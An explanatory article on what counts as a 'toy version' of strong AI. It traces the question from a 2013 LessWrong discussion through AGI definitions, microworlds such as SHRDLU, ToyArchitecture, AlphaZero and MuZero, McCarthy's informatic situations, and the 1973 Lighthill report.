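# Toy versions of strong AI: what counts as one, and how to judge whether a partial system could become general

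## What is a toy version of strong AI?

Strong AI, which most researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine with the general problem-solving ability of a human. A toy version of strong AI is a simplified system whose makers offer it as a small-scale demonstration of how general intelligence could work. AI researchers have built many such systems since the 1960s, along with far more programs that nobody expected to do more than one job. The two are hard to tell apart because "toy" is both a technical term and an insult, and because many AI systems combine several parts, such as a program that processes language and a search engine that supplies it with facts.

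All of these difficulties came up in a July 2013 exchange about embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body. It took place in a thread for welcoming new members on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The argument began with a claim that a robot that could neither point nor see other people pointing would misunderstand a great deal. Someone replied that two people on the telephone can't see each other point either, and they manage fine. Richard Kennaway remarked that the embodied approach had been prominent since the 1980s, and that if it worked "beyond the toy projects that AGI attempts always produce", the results would be visible by now.

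Another commenter replied that the results were visible but people had stopped calling them AI. The commenter cited radar systems that locked on to enemy planes in Alan Turing's day, search engines that answer spoken questions, mapping software, chess programs that beat humans, and self-driving cars. The commenter granted that these weren't strong AI but said they weren't toys either.

Another participant pointed out that the two sides were using the word "toy" differently. A toy can be a thing of no practical use, and in that sense Kennaway's claim is false, because radar and search engines are plainly useful. But Kennaway meant a toy model, a simplified version of something larger, and was claiming that attempts at AGI had produced only small imitations of it. The participant added that, on this reading, the complaint counts against AGI in general and not just against robots with bodies.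 Whether something is useful doesn't determine whether it is a toy model. A pocket calculator is useful but isn't a simplified mathematician, and a scale model of a bridge carries no traffic, but engineers can learn from it how the real bridge will behave in wind.

One commenter in the thread had trouble picturing a simplified version of strong AI, and asked whether a natural language processing system connected to a modern search engine would count as a toy version. Such a system is obviously not generally intelligent, but it performs functions that almost any AGI would need. The commenter reasoned that its implementation probably would not extend to an AGI, since otherwise AGI would already exist.

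Machines of this kind had existed for years by 2013. One of them, AskMSR, answered questions beginning with "who" or "when". Michael Nielsen describes the idea behind it as crude language processing with a lot of data doing at least as well as sophisticated language processing with a little. Another, by a researcher named Roussinov, used the web to answer "Who's the CEO of IBM?" with a full sentence naming Samuel Palmisano, which was correct in April 2005. *Web search technology* (2005), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, presented Roussinov's system as a better search engine and also suggested that similar systems might help people develop and test artificial intelligence. The system could therefore count as both a practical tool and a toy version of strong AI.

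Google co-founder Larry Page went further. In a question session at Stanford in May 2002, recounted in O'Reilly's *Artificial Intelligence*, he said that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", a term for problems as hard as building strong AI. Page evidently saw the search engine of 2002 as an early stage of an AI, though most of its users saw it as a way to find web pages. The program was the same in either case, so we can't tell from usefulness alone whether something is a toy version of strong AI.

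### Toy problems, toy models, microworlds and narrow systems

A toy problem is a simplified task that researchers use to study or demonstrate a method, and its solution has little use in itself. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines a *toy problem* as a deliberately oversimplified case of a hard problem, used to try out algorithms for the real one. The entry adds that the term is "sometimes used pejoratively", so programmers also used "toy" both neutrally and as a criticism.

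Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig draw a similar line in their standard AI textbook. They separate standardized problems, which exist to illustrate or exercise a method, from real-world problems, whose solutions people actually use. The eight-puzzle is a good example of the standardized sort: eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one gap, and the player slides them until the numbers are in order. Arundel Notes' *Search Problems (Russell Norvig)* (2021), a reader's notes on the relevant chapter, gives the formal recipe behind it. A search problem needs six things:

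- a set of possible states (here, arrangements of the tiles);
- a starting state;
- one or more goal states;
- a list of the actions available in each state (here, the two to four slides that the gap permits);
- a transition model, written Result(s, a), which gives the state that follows from taking action a in state s;
- a cost for each action (here, one per slide).

A solution is a path of actions from the start to a goal, and an optimal solution is the path with the lowest total cost. The eight tiles and the gap have 9! = 362,880 arrangements, half of which are reachable from any given start, so a computer can go through every one of them. Solving the eight-puzzle has no practical use, but the same six ingredients also describe problems whose answers people need, such as planning an airline journey, laying out the cells of a computer chip, or finding an order in which to assemble a motor.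 A practical algorithm for these problems often has to ignore nearly all of the possible states.

Arundel Notes quotes Russell and Norvig's two tests for whether a simplification is a model of the larger thing or merely something smaller. An abstraction is valid if any solution to the simplified problem can be expanded into a solution in the more detailed world. It is useful if each step of the simplified solution is easier to carry out than the original problem. For example, a driving route written as a list of towns leaves out every bend and traffic light. It is valid as long as a driver can get from each town to the next, and useful because driving to the next town is easier than planning the whole trip.

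Toy models in science work more loosely. Physicists, for instance, can treat a gas as a collection of tiny hard balls, which leaves out nearly everything about molecules but still explains why the pressure in a sealed container rises as the gas gets hotter. A toy model is useful if it keeps the feature that matters, and physicists can check this by measuring real gases. The builder of a toy version of strong AI has no full-sized machine to compare it with, so the claim that the toy keeps the right feature is partly a guess.

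A microworld is a small artificial domain in which a programmer can write down everything relevant. The classic example is a table with coloured blocks on it. The program can store a complete list of the blocks, their shapes and colours, and which one rests on which, and nothing outside the list can affect the outcome. Unlike a toy problem, which is a single task, a microworld allows many tasks, such as stacking the red blocks, finding the largest block, or explaining why the green pyramid had to move.

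A narrow system is one that its developers built or trained for one kind of task, however well it does that task. A chess program that beats every human player but cannot do anything else is narrow. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes at length a *Forbes* essay in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined narrow AI more favourably, as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. His examples included programs that diagnose heart disease and land aeroplanes, and he thought modern civilization would stop functioning without such software. *Stronger* (Craft, 2016) used the term more dismissively. It counted Siri, Google and IBM's quiz-playing machine Watson as narrow, "adept at one task only", and described them as designed to give an impression of intelligence.

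A system that does only one task can still cover many topics. A search engine handles almost any topic, from medieval history to plumbing, but it does the same kind of thing with each. This is part of why the commenter's hybrid was so hard to classify.

### Strong AI and AGI

The phrase "strong AI" has two meanings, and a system can fit one without fitting the other. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used it for the thesis that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He used "weak AI" for the more modest view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger,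 the program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so.

Searle replied with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, so skilfully that the answers look like a native speaker's. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing the person lacks.

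Searle's argument concerns understanding, not range. If Schank's program had literally understood its restaurant stories, it would have vindicated strong AI in Searle's sense while remaining as narrow as a chess program. Conversely, a machine could do everything a person can do and, if Searle is right, understand none of it. Kurzweil used the phrase in the sense that matters for toys and narrow systems: "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". The LessWrong commenters used it that way too. Kurzweil also estimated that 10 quadrillion calculations a second would match all the regions of the brain, and expected hardware to reach that speed by 2020. That left the algorithms in dispute, according to the summary in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). The figure measures only computing speed, so a computer could reach it while running nothing but a chess program.

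*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in essentially any operation that would otherwise need it. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which appeared in 2007 with Cassio Pennachin as co-editor. The book's definition also required that an AGI be able to learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created.

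Current definitions disagree, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several of them. Some concern the economic tasks a system can complete, and others its mental abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, visual processing and the storage of new long-term memories, and count a system as an AGI when it scores 100%. A system that could retain nothing new after its training would therefore score at most 90%. They leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system could pass their test and fail an economic one.

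Some systems are neither narrow nor general. Hendrycks and colleagues judged the AI models of 2025 to be narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some tasks. That description also fits a chess program, but OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the models they tested, scored points in nine of the ten abilities and 57% overall, so it was neither a one-task system nor, by their definition, an AGI.

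### Three things that can generalise

Generalising, in the sense that matters for strong AI, means succeeding on tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. People say "it generalises" about three different things, and much confusion comes from not specifying what "it" refers to.

Suppose a developer trains a program to recognise dog breeds from photographs. The program might generalise. At a minimum, it should name the breed of a dog it has never seen, but that is the same task with new pictures. It would generalise in the demanding sense if it could also judge from a photograph whether a dog was ill, without any preparation for that task. The method might generalise even if the program doesn't. The developer could run the same training procedure on X-ray images and get a second program that recognises fractures, though neither program could do the other's job. The idea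 behind the method, that a machine can learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote, could be right about intelligence as a whole even if this training procedure only ever worked on photographs.

This makes much of the 2013 disagreement easier to follow. Kennaway judged an idea, embodiment, by the record of the programs and robots built on it. The commenter with the search engine doubted that the "implementation" would carry over to an AGI, and that doubt concerns a particular program and perhaps the method behind it. Someone could fully share it and still think that joining language to a large store of facts was a sound idea. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition is stricter than either, because it requires the finished system itself to take on new problems, so a training method that produces a thousand excellent narrow programs does not meet it.

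The exchange leaves three questions open. The first is what counts as a toy, since a program may be useful, a model of something larger, or both. The second is how to judge whether a partial system could become general, since "become" might mean training the same system further, running the same method at a larger scale, or starting over from the same idea. The third is how to classify a hybrid, a system made of separately built parts.

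The last of these has grown more pressing since 2013, because the commenter's odd test case now resembles an ordinary product. Burnell and colleagues observe that modern AI systems come with instructions, tools, and sometimes the ability to call on other AI systems. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that this makes the intelligence testers attribute to a model depend, awkwardly, on its harness, the software that manages its prompts, memory and tools. It is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Some people would welcome that consequence. One LessWrong commenter described building AGI by assembling thousands or even millions of narrow components. A critic asked what, besides "then a miracle occurs", was supposed to happen once all the parts were in place.

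## How does a toy differ from a narrow but useful system?

We can infer little about whether a system is general from whether it is useful, or the reverse. Five examples show this: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, an ordinary route planner, a program that moves blocks in a miniature world, the research system Soar, and ToyArchitecture, whose makers called it a toy.

| System | Useful in itself? | Can it take on unforeseen tasks? | Toy version of strong AI? |
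|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes, for chess | No | No |
| Route planner | Yes | No | No |
| Blocks-world program | No | No | Only if its builders offer it as a model of general thinking |
| Soar | Mainly for research | Its framework suits many tasks, but each needs new knowledge | Yes |
| ToyArchitecture | No | Its design suits several tasks, but each needs new training | Yes |

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It played the full game, so its task was not simplified. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that programs of this type score a position using features that human experts devised, such as pawn structure and king safety. They then search a vast number of continuations, using shortcuts that only make sense in chess. Adapting such a program to another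 problem takes a great deal of human work. John McCarthy (2006) complained in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* that Deep Blue could not express in its internal language the fact that it was a chess program, let alone draw conclusions from it.

A route planner is more useful than Deep Blue and just as narrow. It treats a map as a set of junctions joined by roads, each with a travel time, and finds the quickest path. It can't warn drivers that a shop will be closed when they arrive unless a programmer has added opening hours.

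The blocks-world program is neither useful nor general. It rearranges imaginary blocks that nobody needs rearranged, and it can do nothing else.

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed framework of memory, decision and learning mechanisms that its designers intend to support every kind of thinking. Pei Wang (2007), in his online guide *Artificial General Intelligence*, places Soar among projects that try to reproduce a whole collection of mental functions. In his view, such projects are difficult because existing AI techniques are fragmented and rigid, and so work badly together. The guide also covers ACT-R, a similar architecture, for which researchers write a separate model for each task, such as solving a puzzle or controlling an aircraft, and add assumptions about that task. Soar's users also have to supply knowledge for each new task, so the framework is more general than any one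 program that runs on it.

### What ToyArchitecture kept and left out

*ToyArchitecture* is the clearest case of a deliberate toy version. Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues (2019), who worked at the general AI research company GoodAI, wanted a middle course between small improvements to narrow programs and grand theories that no computer can run. They hoped that one simple design could meet, or grow to meet, as many requirements for general intelligence as possible. They called it a toy because they kept every part simple enough to inspect, even if this reduced performance, so that faults would be easy to find.

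The system consists of units called Experts, arranged in layers. Each Expert sorts its input into a fixed number of categories, learns which sequences of categories tend to occur, and predicts the next one. It passes a summary to the layer above, so higher Experts handle longer stretches of time and more abstract patterns. They send context and goals back down. The lowest Experts can also choose actions. The design keeps a learned model of the world, the ability to act, learning from rewards, and planning at several levels.

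Vítků and colleagues ran five small experiments:

- One Expert learned a 434-frame video of a bird well enough to replay it from memory.
- For a recording of someone saying the numbers one to nine, a single Expert got stuck repeating two words, but three stacked Experts replayed the whole recording correctly.
- Two Experts that competed over the same picture of the video game Pong separated it into its two moving parts, one representing the ball and the other the paddle.
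- Two stacked Experts learned to find a reward on a small grid, although in at least one run they formed poor categories and the system struggled.
- One Expert learned to drive round a simulated race track, and could then drive on new tracks that had the same colours.

The audio result is the best evidence for the design, because it isolates the contribution of the layers. The five tasks together are weaker evidence of generality, because the researchers arranged the Experts differently for different experiments and chose the number of categories by hand, and no single trained system did all five. Mostly, it was the method that generalised. The race-track driver coped with new tracks, but that was the same task in a new setting.

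In ToyArchitecture, an Expert had no efficient way to make other Experts learn categories that suited its needs, which Vítků and colleagues considered the biggest practical limitation. Experts in the same layer also coordinated poorly. The team did not know whether the design could support abstract reasoning, and had only partly addressed how a system could keep adding knowledge without damaging what it already had. ToyArchitecture's performance was "far behind" that of comparable systems based on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

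### Where researchers draw the line

One way to separate toy versions of strong AI from narrow tools is by their builders' aim. Wang uses this test for his list of representative AGI projects, leaving out IBM's quiz machine Watson and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo because they were not clearly oriented towards AGI. The test is easy to apply, but it concerns the builders more than the machine. Two teams could write identical programs and get different verdicts because only one was aiming for AGI. Larry Page's remarks about an "AI-complete" search engine would be enough to make Google count as a toy version of strong AI.

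Other researchers look for the main mental faculties, each in a simple form. Wang writes that an AGI should combine many functions, such as learning, reasoning, perceiving and communicating. Deep Blue does badly on this test and ToyArchitecture does much better. But it is hard to decide how simple a faculty can be before it stops counting. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too hot or too cold. A thermostat also senses the temperature and acts on it, so a lenient judge could find several faculties in a device that nobody would call a model of the mind.

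A stricter test is whether the system can take on a task its builders did not foresee. Wang and his colleague Ben Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, but must have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". This test comes closest to what "general" means, but the word "potential" makes it hard to fail, since builders can always reply that a system did badly because it had the wrong experience. The test works better if the tester gives a finished system a new task and forbids any reprogramming. Deep Blue, the route planner and the blocks-world program would all fail immediately, and McCarthy offered a reason why.

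### McCarthy's two informatic situations

McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, used the term "informatic situation" for the kinds of information available to a person, animal or program and the ways it can reason. In a bounded informatic situation, someone has decided in advance which phenomena to consider. For example, astronomers who calculate orbits from Newton's law of gravity often ignore the gas escaping from a comet. If the gas turns out to matter, they have to write a new theory.

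The blocks world is bounded in the same way. A program can record that block x is on block y, written On(x, y), or that block x is at location l, written At(x, l). It cannot record that one block is partly on another. This causes no problems as long as the program never puts a block in an ambiguous position.

Useful programs can be as limited as toys. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, worked with diseases, symptoms and drugs, but could not represent doctors or events happening in time. Its users could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died. McCarthy (1989) observed that MYCIN was proficient at diagnosing bacterial infections although it contained no information about what a bacterium or a hospital was, and that such programs had still become a useful technology. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) had earlier called them "brittle",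 meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had contemplated. A program that diagnoses infections is far more valuable than one that stacks blocks, but both are hard to extend in this way.

The common-sense informatic situation is the one people are normally in. They know only some of the facts, many of their concepts are vague, and nothing fixes in advance which facts could become relevant. McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, illustrated this with an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The expected answer is to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom, and multiply the difference by the ratio of the density of mercury to that of air. (The ratio is about 11,000, so a drop of one millimetre of mercury means roughly 11 metres of building.) But a student could also:

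- drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall;
- compare the shadow of the barometer with the shadow of the building;
- climb down the wall, using the barometer as a measuring rod;
- lower the barometer on a string and measure the string;
- offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the height;
- ignore the barometer, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

A program that only calculates heights from air pressure is in a bounded situation, but whoever grades these answers is in an unbounded one. The grader has to know about falling objects, shadows, string and what janitors might want, and no list would cover every answer a student could think of.

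This requires nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion without contradicting any earlier fact. When we hear about a bird, we assume it can fly, but we drop that assumption if we learn it is a penguin. Ordinary mathematical proof doesn't work this way, because adding an axiom can't make a proved theorem unprovable.

People also simplify problems. A student starting on the barometer problem will probably think only about air pressure at first. But people can step outside their simplifications. McCarthy described a woman buying dinner who remembers that her son, who is flying in that afternoon, likes steak. She decides to check whether his plane is on time, so facts about airlines become relevant to buying meat. When a bounded program leaves out something important, a person has to redesign it from outside, but nobody is available to do this for a human.

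McCarthy saw some use for bounded programs as parts of something larger. He noted in a set of slides that a schematic blocks world can control a robot that stacks real blocks, as long as nothing missing from the program's description gets in the way. He complained that researchers had settled for bounded programs and so redefined AI, leaving people to do part of the job that a human-level machine would have to do itself. He wrote before large language models, which can grade all of these barometer answers. The story is old and famous, though, so a model may well have been trained on it, and a newly invented problem would be a better test.

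### A hard case: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

Three DeepMind programs are harder to classify than Deep Blue because each trained program was narrow, but the method behind it was extended to more and more tasks.

AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, played only Go. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself, without studying any human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was also stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player.

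AlphaZero followed two months later and covered chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. To make one system work for all three games, Silver and colleagues removed features that relied on peculiarities of Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, which isn't true in chess, where pawns only move forward. It had also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, but chess players often draw.

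The core of AlphaZero is a neural network that looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. A search procedure uses these to explore possible continuations and arrives at its own, usually better, move probabilities, π. When the game ends with a result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), the training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings, θ, to reduce this quantity:

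l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those produced by the search, and the third penalises large parameter values. The formula doesn't refer to chess or Go, so the same procedure can train a player of either game.

But it has to train a separate player from scratch for each game. DeepMind's training runs took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. The chess player lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, but its skill didn't carry over to the other games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well either. Part of the reason is that networks for different games have different outputs. The chess network has no output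 for placing a stone, because all of the 4,672 possible moves it gives probabilities for involve moving a piece. The Go network has 362 options, which are a stone on any of 361 points or a pass.

MuZero removed the need to supply the rules. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out what position a move leads to, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero replaced all three with a model that it learns from experience. One part of the model turns the board or screen into an internal summary. Another takes a summary and an imagined move, and predicts the next summary and any immediate reward. The program then estimates good moves and the likely outcome from each summary. The summary doesn't have to describe the board accurately, as long as it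 leads to good predictions. MuZero was still given the legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it imagined.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games, outscoring the previous best program on 42 of them. DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game. Later work applied the method outside games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a project that used MuZero to control video compression.

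So the method went from one game to sixty in about two years, although no trained program learned a second game. Someone who tests only finished systems has to call all of these programs narrow, but someone who tests methods can reasonably say that DeepMind had found a fairly general one. AlphaZero and Deep Blue do the same job at chess, and we can tell only from how they were made that AlphaZero's method, unlike Deep Blue's, could be used for other games.

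Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method also did not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker. In McCarthy's terms, MuZero learned the rules of a bounded situation, but people still set the bounds by deciding what the program could observe, which 18 joystick actions it could take in the Atari games, and what counted as a reward.

### Is the division arbitrary?

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, objects to the whole division. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" appealed to researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had distracted the field from its original goal. Bryson, who was working in AI when the term became popular, regards it as a pejorative. She thinks it arbitrarily split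 researchers into those doing meaningful work on machines that could do everything and everyone else, whose more limited aims seemed frivolous. Yet work on many of those limited aims, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

AlphaZero's history supports her, since its general algorithm began as a way to play Go. Wang's own list also makes a clean division harder. It leaves out AlphaGo but includes ChatGPT, which grew out of work on predicting the next word in a text, a task that once looked as narrow as any board game.

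AGI researchers had answered similar complaints long before. In the introduction to the proceedings of a 2006 workshop, Wang and Goertzel replied to the objections that AI research already included AGI and that special-purpose systems work better than general ones. Wang explains that for many in the field, AGI is the original goal of AI, and the "G" separates it from the work on specific problems that had come to be called AI. He accepts that both groups use many of the same techniques, but argues that building them into a general-purpose system leads to very different design decisions. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson describe the two goals as building "minds" and building "tools". They argue that studying abilities such as lifelong learning separately makes AGI harder to achieve, because these abilities depend on one another.

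This is a good defence of having a separate name for a separate goal, but it doesn't show that people who pursue the goal directly contribute more towards it, which is the assumption Bryson objected to. A researcher who only wants to win at Go can contribute more, by finding a method that works on other problems, than one who aims at a general mind and produces nothing that lasts.

The record of narrow AI also looks worse than it is because people tend to stop calling a task AI once computers can do it, which is known as the "AI effect". Chess seemed to require intelligence until Deep Blue won, and then many people decided that it only required fast calculation. The LessWrong commenter who listed search engines and mapping software in 2013 was making the same complaint. If people stop counting each success as AI, the field will always seem to consist of toys and failures. Counting successes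 like Deep Blue as AI would correct that impression, but it wouldn't make them any more general.

Wang and colleagues think the AI effect occurs because people notice a real difference between conventional programs and human thinking. Such programs solve a problem by a fixed procedure that ignores past experience, whereas a person may tackle the same problem differently the next time. People often explain the effect instead as a loss of mystery: a task stops seeming intelligent once we can see the procedure behind it, and human thought might seem just as mechanical if we understood it fully. Wang and colleagues reject this, but they don't survey why people change their minds, so their own explanation remains a conjecture. It fits Deep Blue better than AlphaZero, which changed constantly with experience during training, although the finished program learned nothing from its matches.

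## Why did programs for miniature worlds not become general?

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, thought a program that moves imaginary blocks would teach researchers something about thinking in general. Around 1970 they made microworlds central to their research. SHRDLU, a program from their laboratory, became one of the most famous demonstrations in AI, but it never grew into a general system. Programs like it failed to become general for three reasons: searches took too long, nobody could write down all the knowledge needed outside the microworld, and programmers gave parts of their programs names that made them sound more capable than they were.

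### The case for microworlds

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) told ARPA, the US military agency that funded them, that AI techniques were already good at puzzles and games. But programs did worse than a small child at anything that required an understanding of space, time or what people want. A year later, in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) admitted that each of their own "toy" programs could do only one kind of thing, and that changing what it did usually required a major redesign.

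Minsky and Papert saw two ways to improve such programs. The "power" strategy was to look for faster computers or better general procedures for search and deduction, which would work the same way on any subject. The "knowledge" strategy was to find better ways of expressing and using particular facts. They favoured knowledge, largely because theorem provers, programs that draw logical conclusions from a list of statements, had worked only when the list was short and carefully chosen. With fewer restrictions, these programs ground to "an exponential stop".

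A mathematician finding the volume of an odd shape knows tricks such as cutting it into familiar shapes, or fitting a familiar shape tightly around it and subtracting the extra volume. The trick doesn't appear in the finished proof, so a program that contains only axioms and proofs lacks the knowledge that made the proof easy to find.

Microworlds were a way to collect this sort of knowledge. Minsky and Papert gave the example of an engineer who first models a machine as having perfectly rigid parts and no friction. In this model, the machine offers infinite resistance at a certain frequency, which is impossible. The engineer recognises this as a sign that the real machine resonates near that frequency, adds friction to the model, and examines that range more closely. Almost every statement in the first model is false of the real machine, but the engineer still learned from it where to look.

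The plan was to build several microworlds, each with its own working problem solver, and then "knit them together". Minsky and Papert guessed that a powerful intelligence could find its way around the real world with the equivalent of fewer than a million statements. Past a certain point, they thought, the system would be able to learn the rest by reading, arguing and experimenting. The plan therefore depended on joining the microworlds, and a program's success in one, even if perfect, would not show that it could be joined to another.

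### One command, step by step

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English sentences, and a simulated robot arm moved blocks and pyramids on a screen. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd said that others in the laboratory were building real arms that stacked blocks, but that SHRDLU never controlled one.

People use everything they know when they interpret a sentence. Winograd (1973) wrote in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that it would be folly to try to give a program all of that knowledge, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program deep knowledge of it.

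One command in Winograd's published conversation with SHRDLU was "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". Grammatically, this could mean that a blue pyramid already on a block should go into the box, or that the blue pyramid should go on top of a block already in the box, and SHRDLU chose the second reading.

| Stage | What SHRDLU did | How far this relied on a closed world |
|---|---|---|
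| First parse | Grouped "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object | Very little, since the grammar covered a large part of English |
| Meaning | Took "the" to indicate a particular object, searched its database for a blue pyramid on a block, and found none | Completely, since it treated anything missing from the database as non-existent |
| Second parse | Took "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as its destination | Indirectly, since it needed the failed search to reject the other reading |
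| Planning | Broke the goal into smaller ones, such as emptying the hand, grasping the pyramid and finding a free space for it | Completely, since it had the exact size and position of every object |
| Reply | Printed "OK" | Completely, since a simulated hand never drops anything by accident |

SHRDLU's main technical advance was that these stages overlapped. It began checking the meaning of a phrase before it had finished parsing the sentence, and the result could change the parse. This was a good idea, and it isn't specific to blocks. But suppose a robot in a real kitchen hears "put the red cup on the tray in the sink" and can't see a red cup on a tray. The cup may be behind the kettle, or look brown in that light, so unlike in SHRDLU's world, failing to find it doesn't settle what the sentence means.

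Users could also teach SHRDLU new words. After one user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU could recognise steeples and build one. This was limited generalisation, because Winograd hadn't programmed in steeples but had programmed in the cubes, pyramids and stacks used to define them.

Other replies showed how little access SHRDLU had to its own workings. It couldn't answer whether one pyramid can support another, because there was no example on the table, even though its code already contained the procedures that would make it fail to stack them.

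In 1974, Winograd told an audience in Tokyo that he would already do many things in SHRDLU very differently (Winograd 1974, *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*). He also said that a program that translated newspapers would need all the varied knowledge that a person brings to the task. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he said he had worked through the famous conversation very carefully, line by line. There was only "some probability" that SHRDLU would answer a question that wasn't in it. He had never tried to make it reliable enough for other people to use, because the pressure at the time was to produce a demonstration.

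By 2000 Winograd had also rejected the assumption behind SHRDLU. He told Vendelø that he believed thinking was mechanical, but did not believe that thinking about a dog meant activating something like a computer symbol for "dog". He expected computers to do more and more tasks through statistics and sheer processing power, as they already did in speech recognition, but thought deeper progress would have to come from biology. His prediction about statistics has held up better so far. Large language models handle far more of English than SHRDLU did, and they learned it from huge amounts of text before anyone had explained how the brain works.

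### Search that grows too fast

Three blocks, A, B and C, on a table with unlimited space can be arranged in 13 ways if all that matters is which block is on which. One arrangement has all three directly on the table. Six have a stack of two and a single block, since any of the three can be the single one and the other two can go in either order. The other six have all three in one stack.

For n blocks in k stacks, the number of arrangements is

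n!/k! × C(n − 1, k − 1)

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 things from n − 1. To see why, put the blocks in a line, which can be done in n! ways, and cut the line into k pieces by choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. Each piece is a stack. Then divide by k!, because it doesn't matter in which order the stacks stand on the table. Adding up the results for every possible k gives 13 arrangements for three blocks and 58,941,091 for ten.

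A computer that examined a million arrangements a second would take about a minute to examine every arrangement of ten blocks. Fifteen blocks would take two years, and twenty would take about ten million years. This is a combinatorial explosion, in which each added item multiplies the number of possibilities. A computer a thousand times faster would still need ten thousand years for twenty blocks.

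Instead of searching through the arrangements, a person can put every block on the table and then build the desired stacks from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most 18 moves for ten blocks, though it might not be the shortest plan. It is a good argument for Minsky and Papert's knowledge strategy, since one fact about blocks saves an enormous search. But this fact doesn't help with chess, or with packing a suitcase, where taking everything out may just return us to the original problem. A programmer who avoids the explosion this way has to find a new trick for each subject.

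The combinatorial explosion became a political issue in Britain in 1973. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an independent opinion of AI. Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He divided the field into three parts. Part A was advanced automation, part C was the use of computers to study the brain, and part B was the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two.

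Lighthill considered B a failure. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, he complained that attempts to build a robot with hand-eye coordination and common sense were entirely disappointing, that chess programs played no better than human amateurs, and that general search procedures quickly became impractical unless programmers added detailed tricks for each problem. He expected researchers to abandon B within 25 years.

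The council published his survey with several responses in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that B was basic research into how intelligence is possible, and so had a purpose of its own. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI's main value was in explaining human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for that work. Roger Needham's views were closer to Lighthill's, and he thought "artificial intelligence" was a harmful label for a mixed collection of activities. Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, defended the field.

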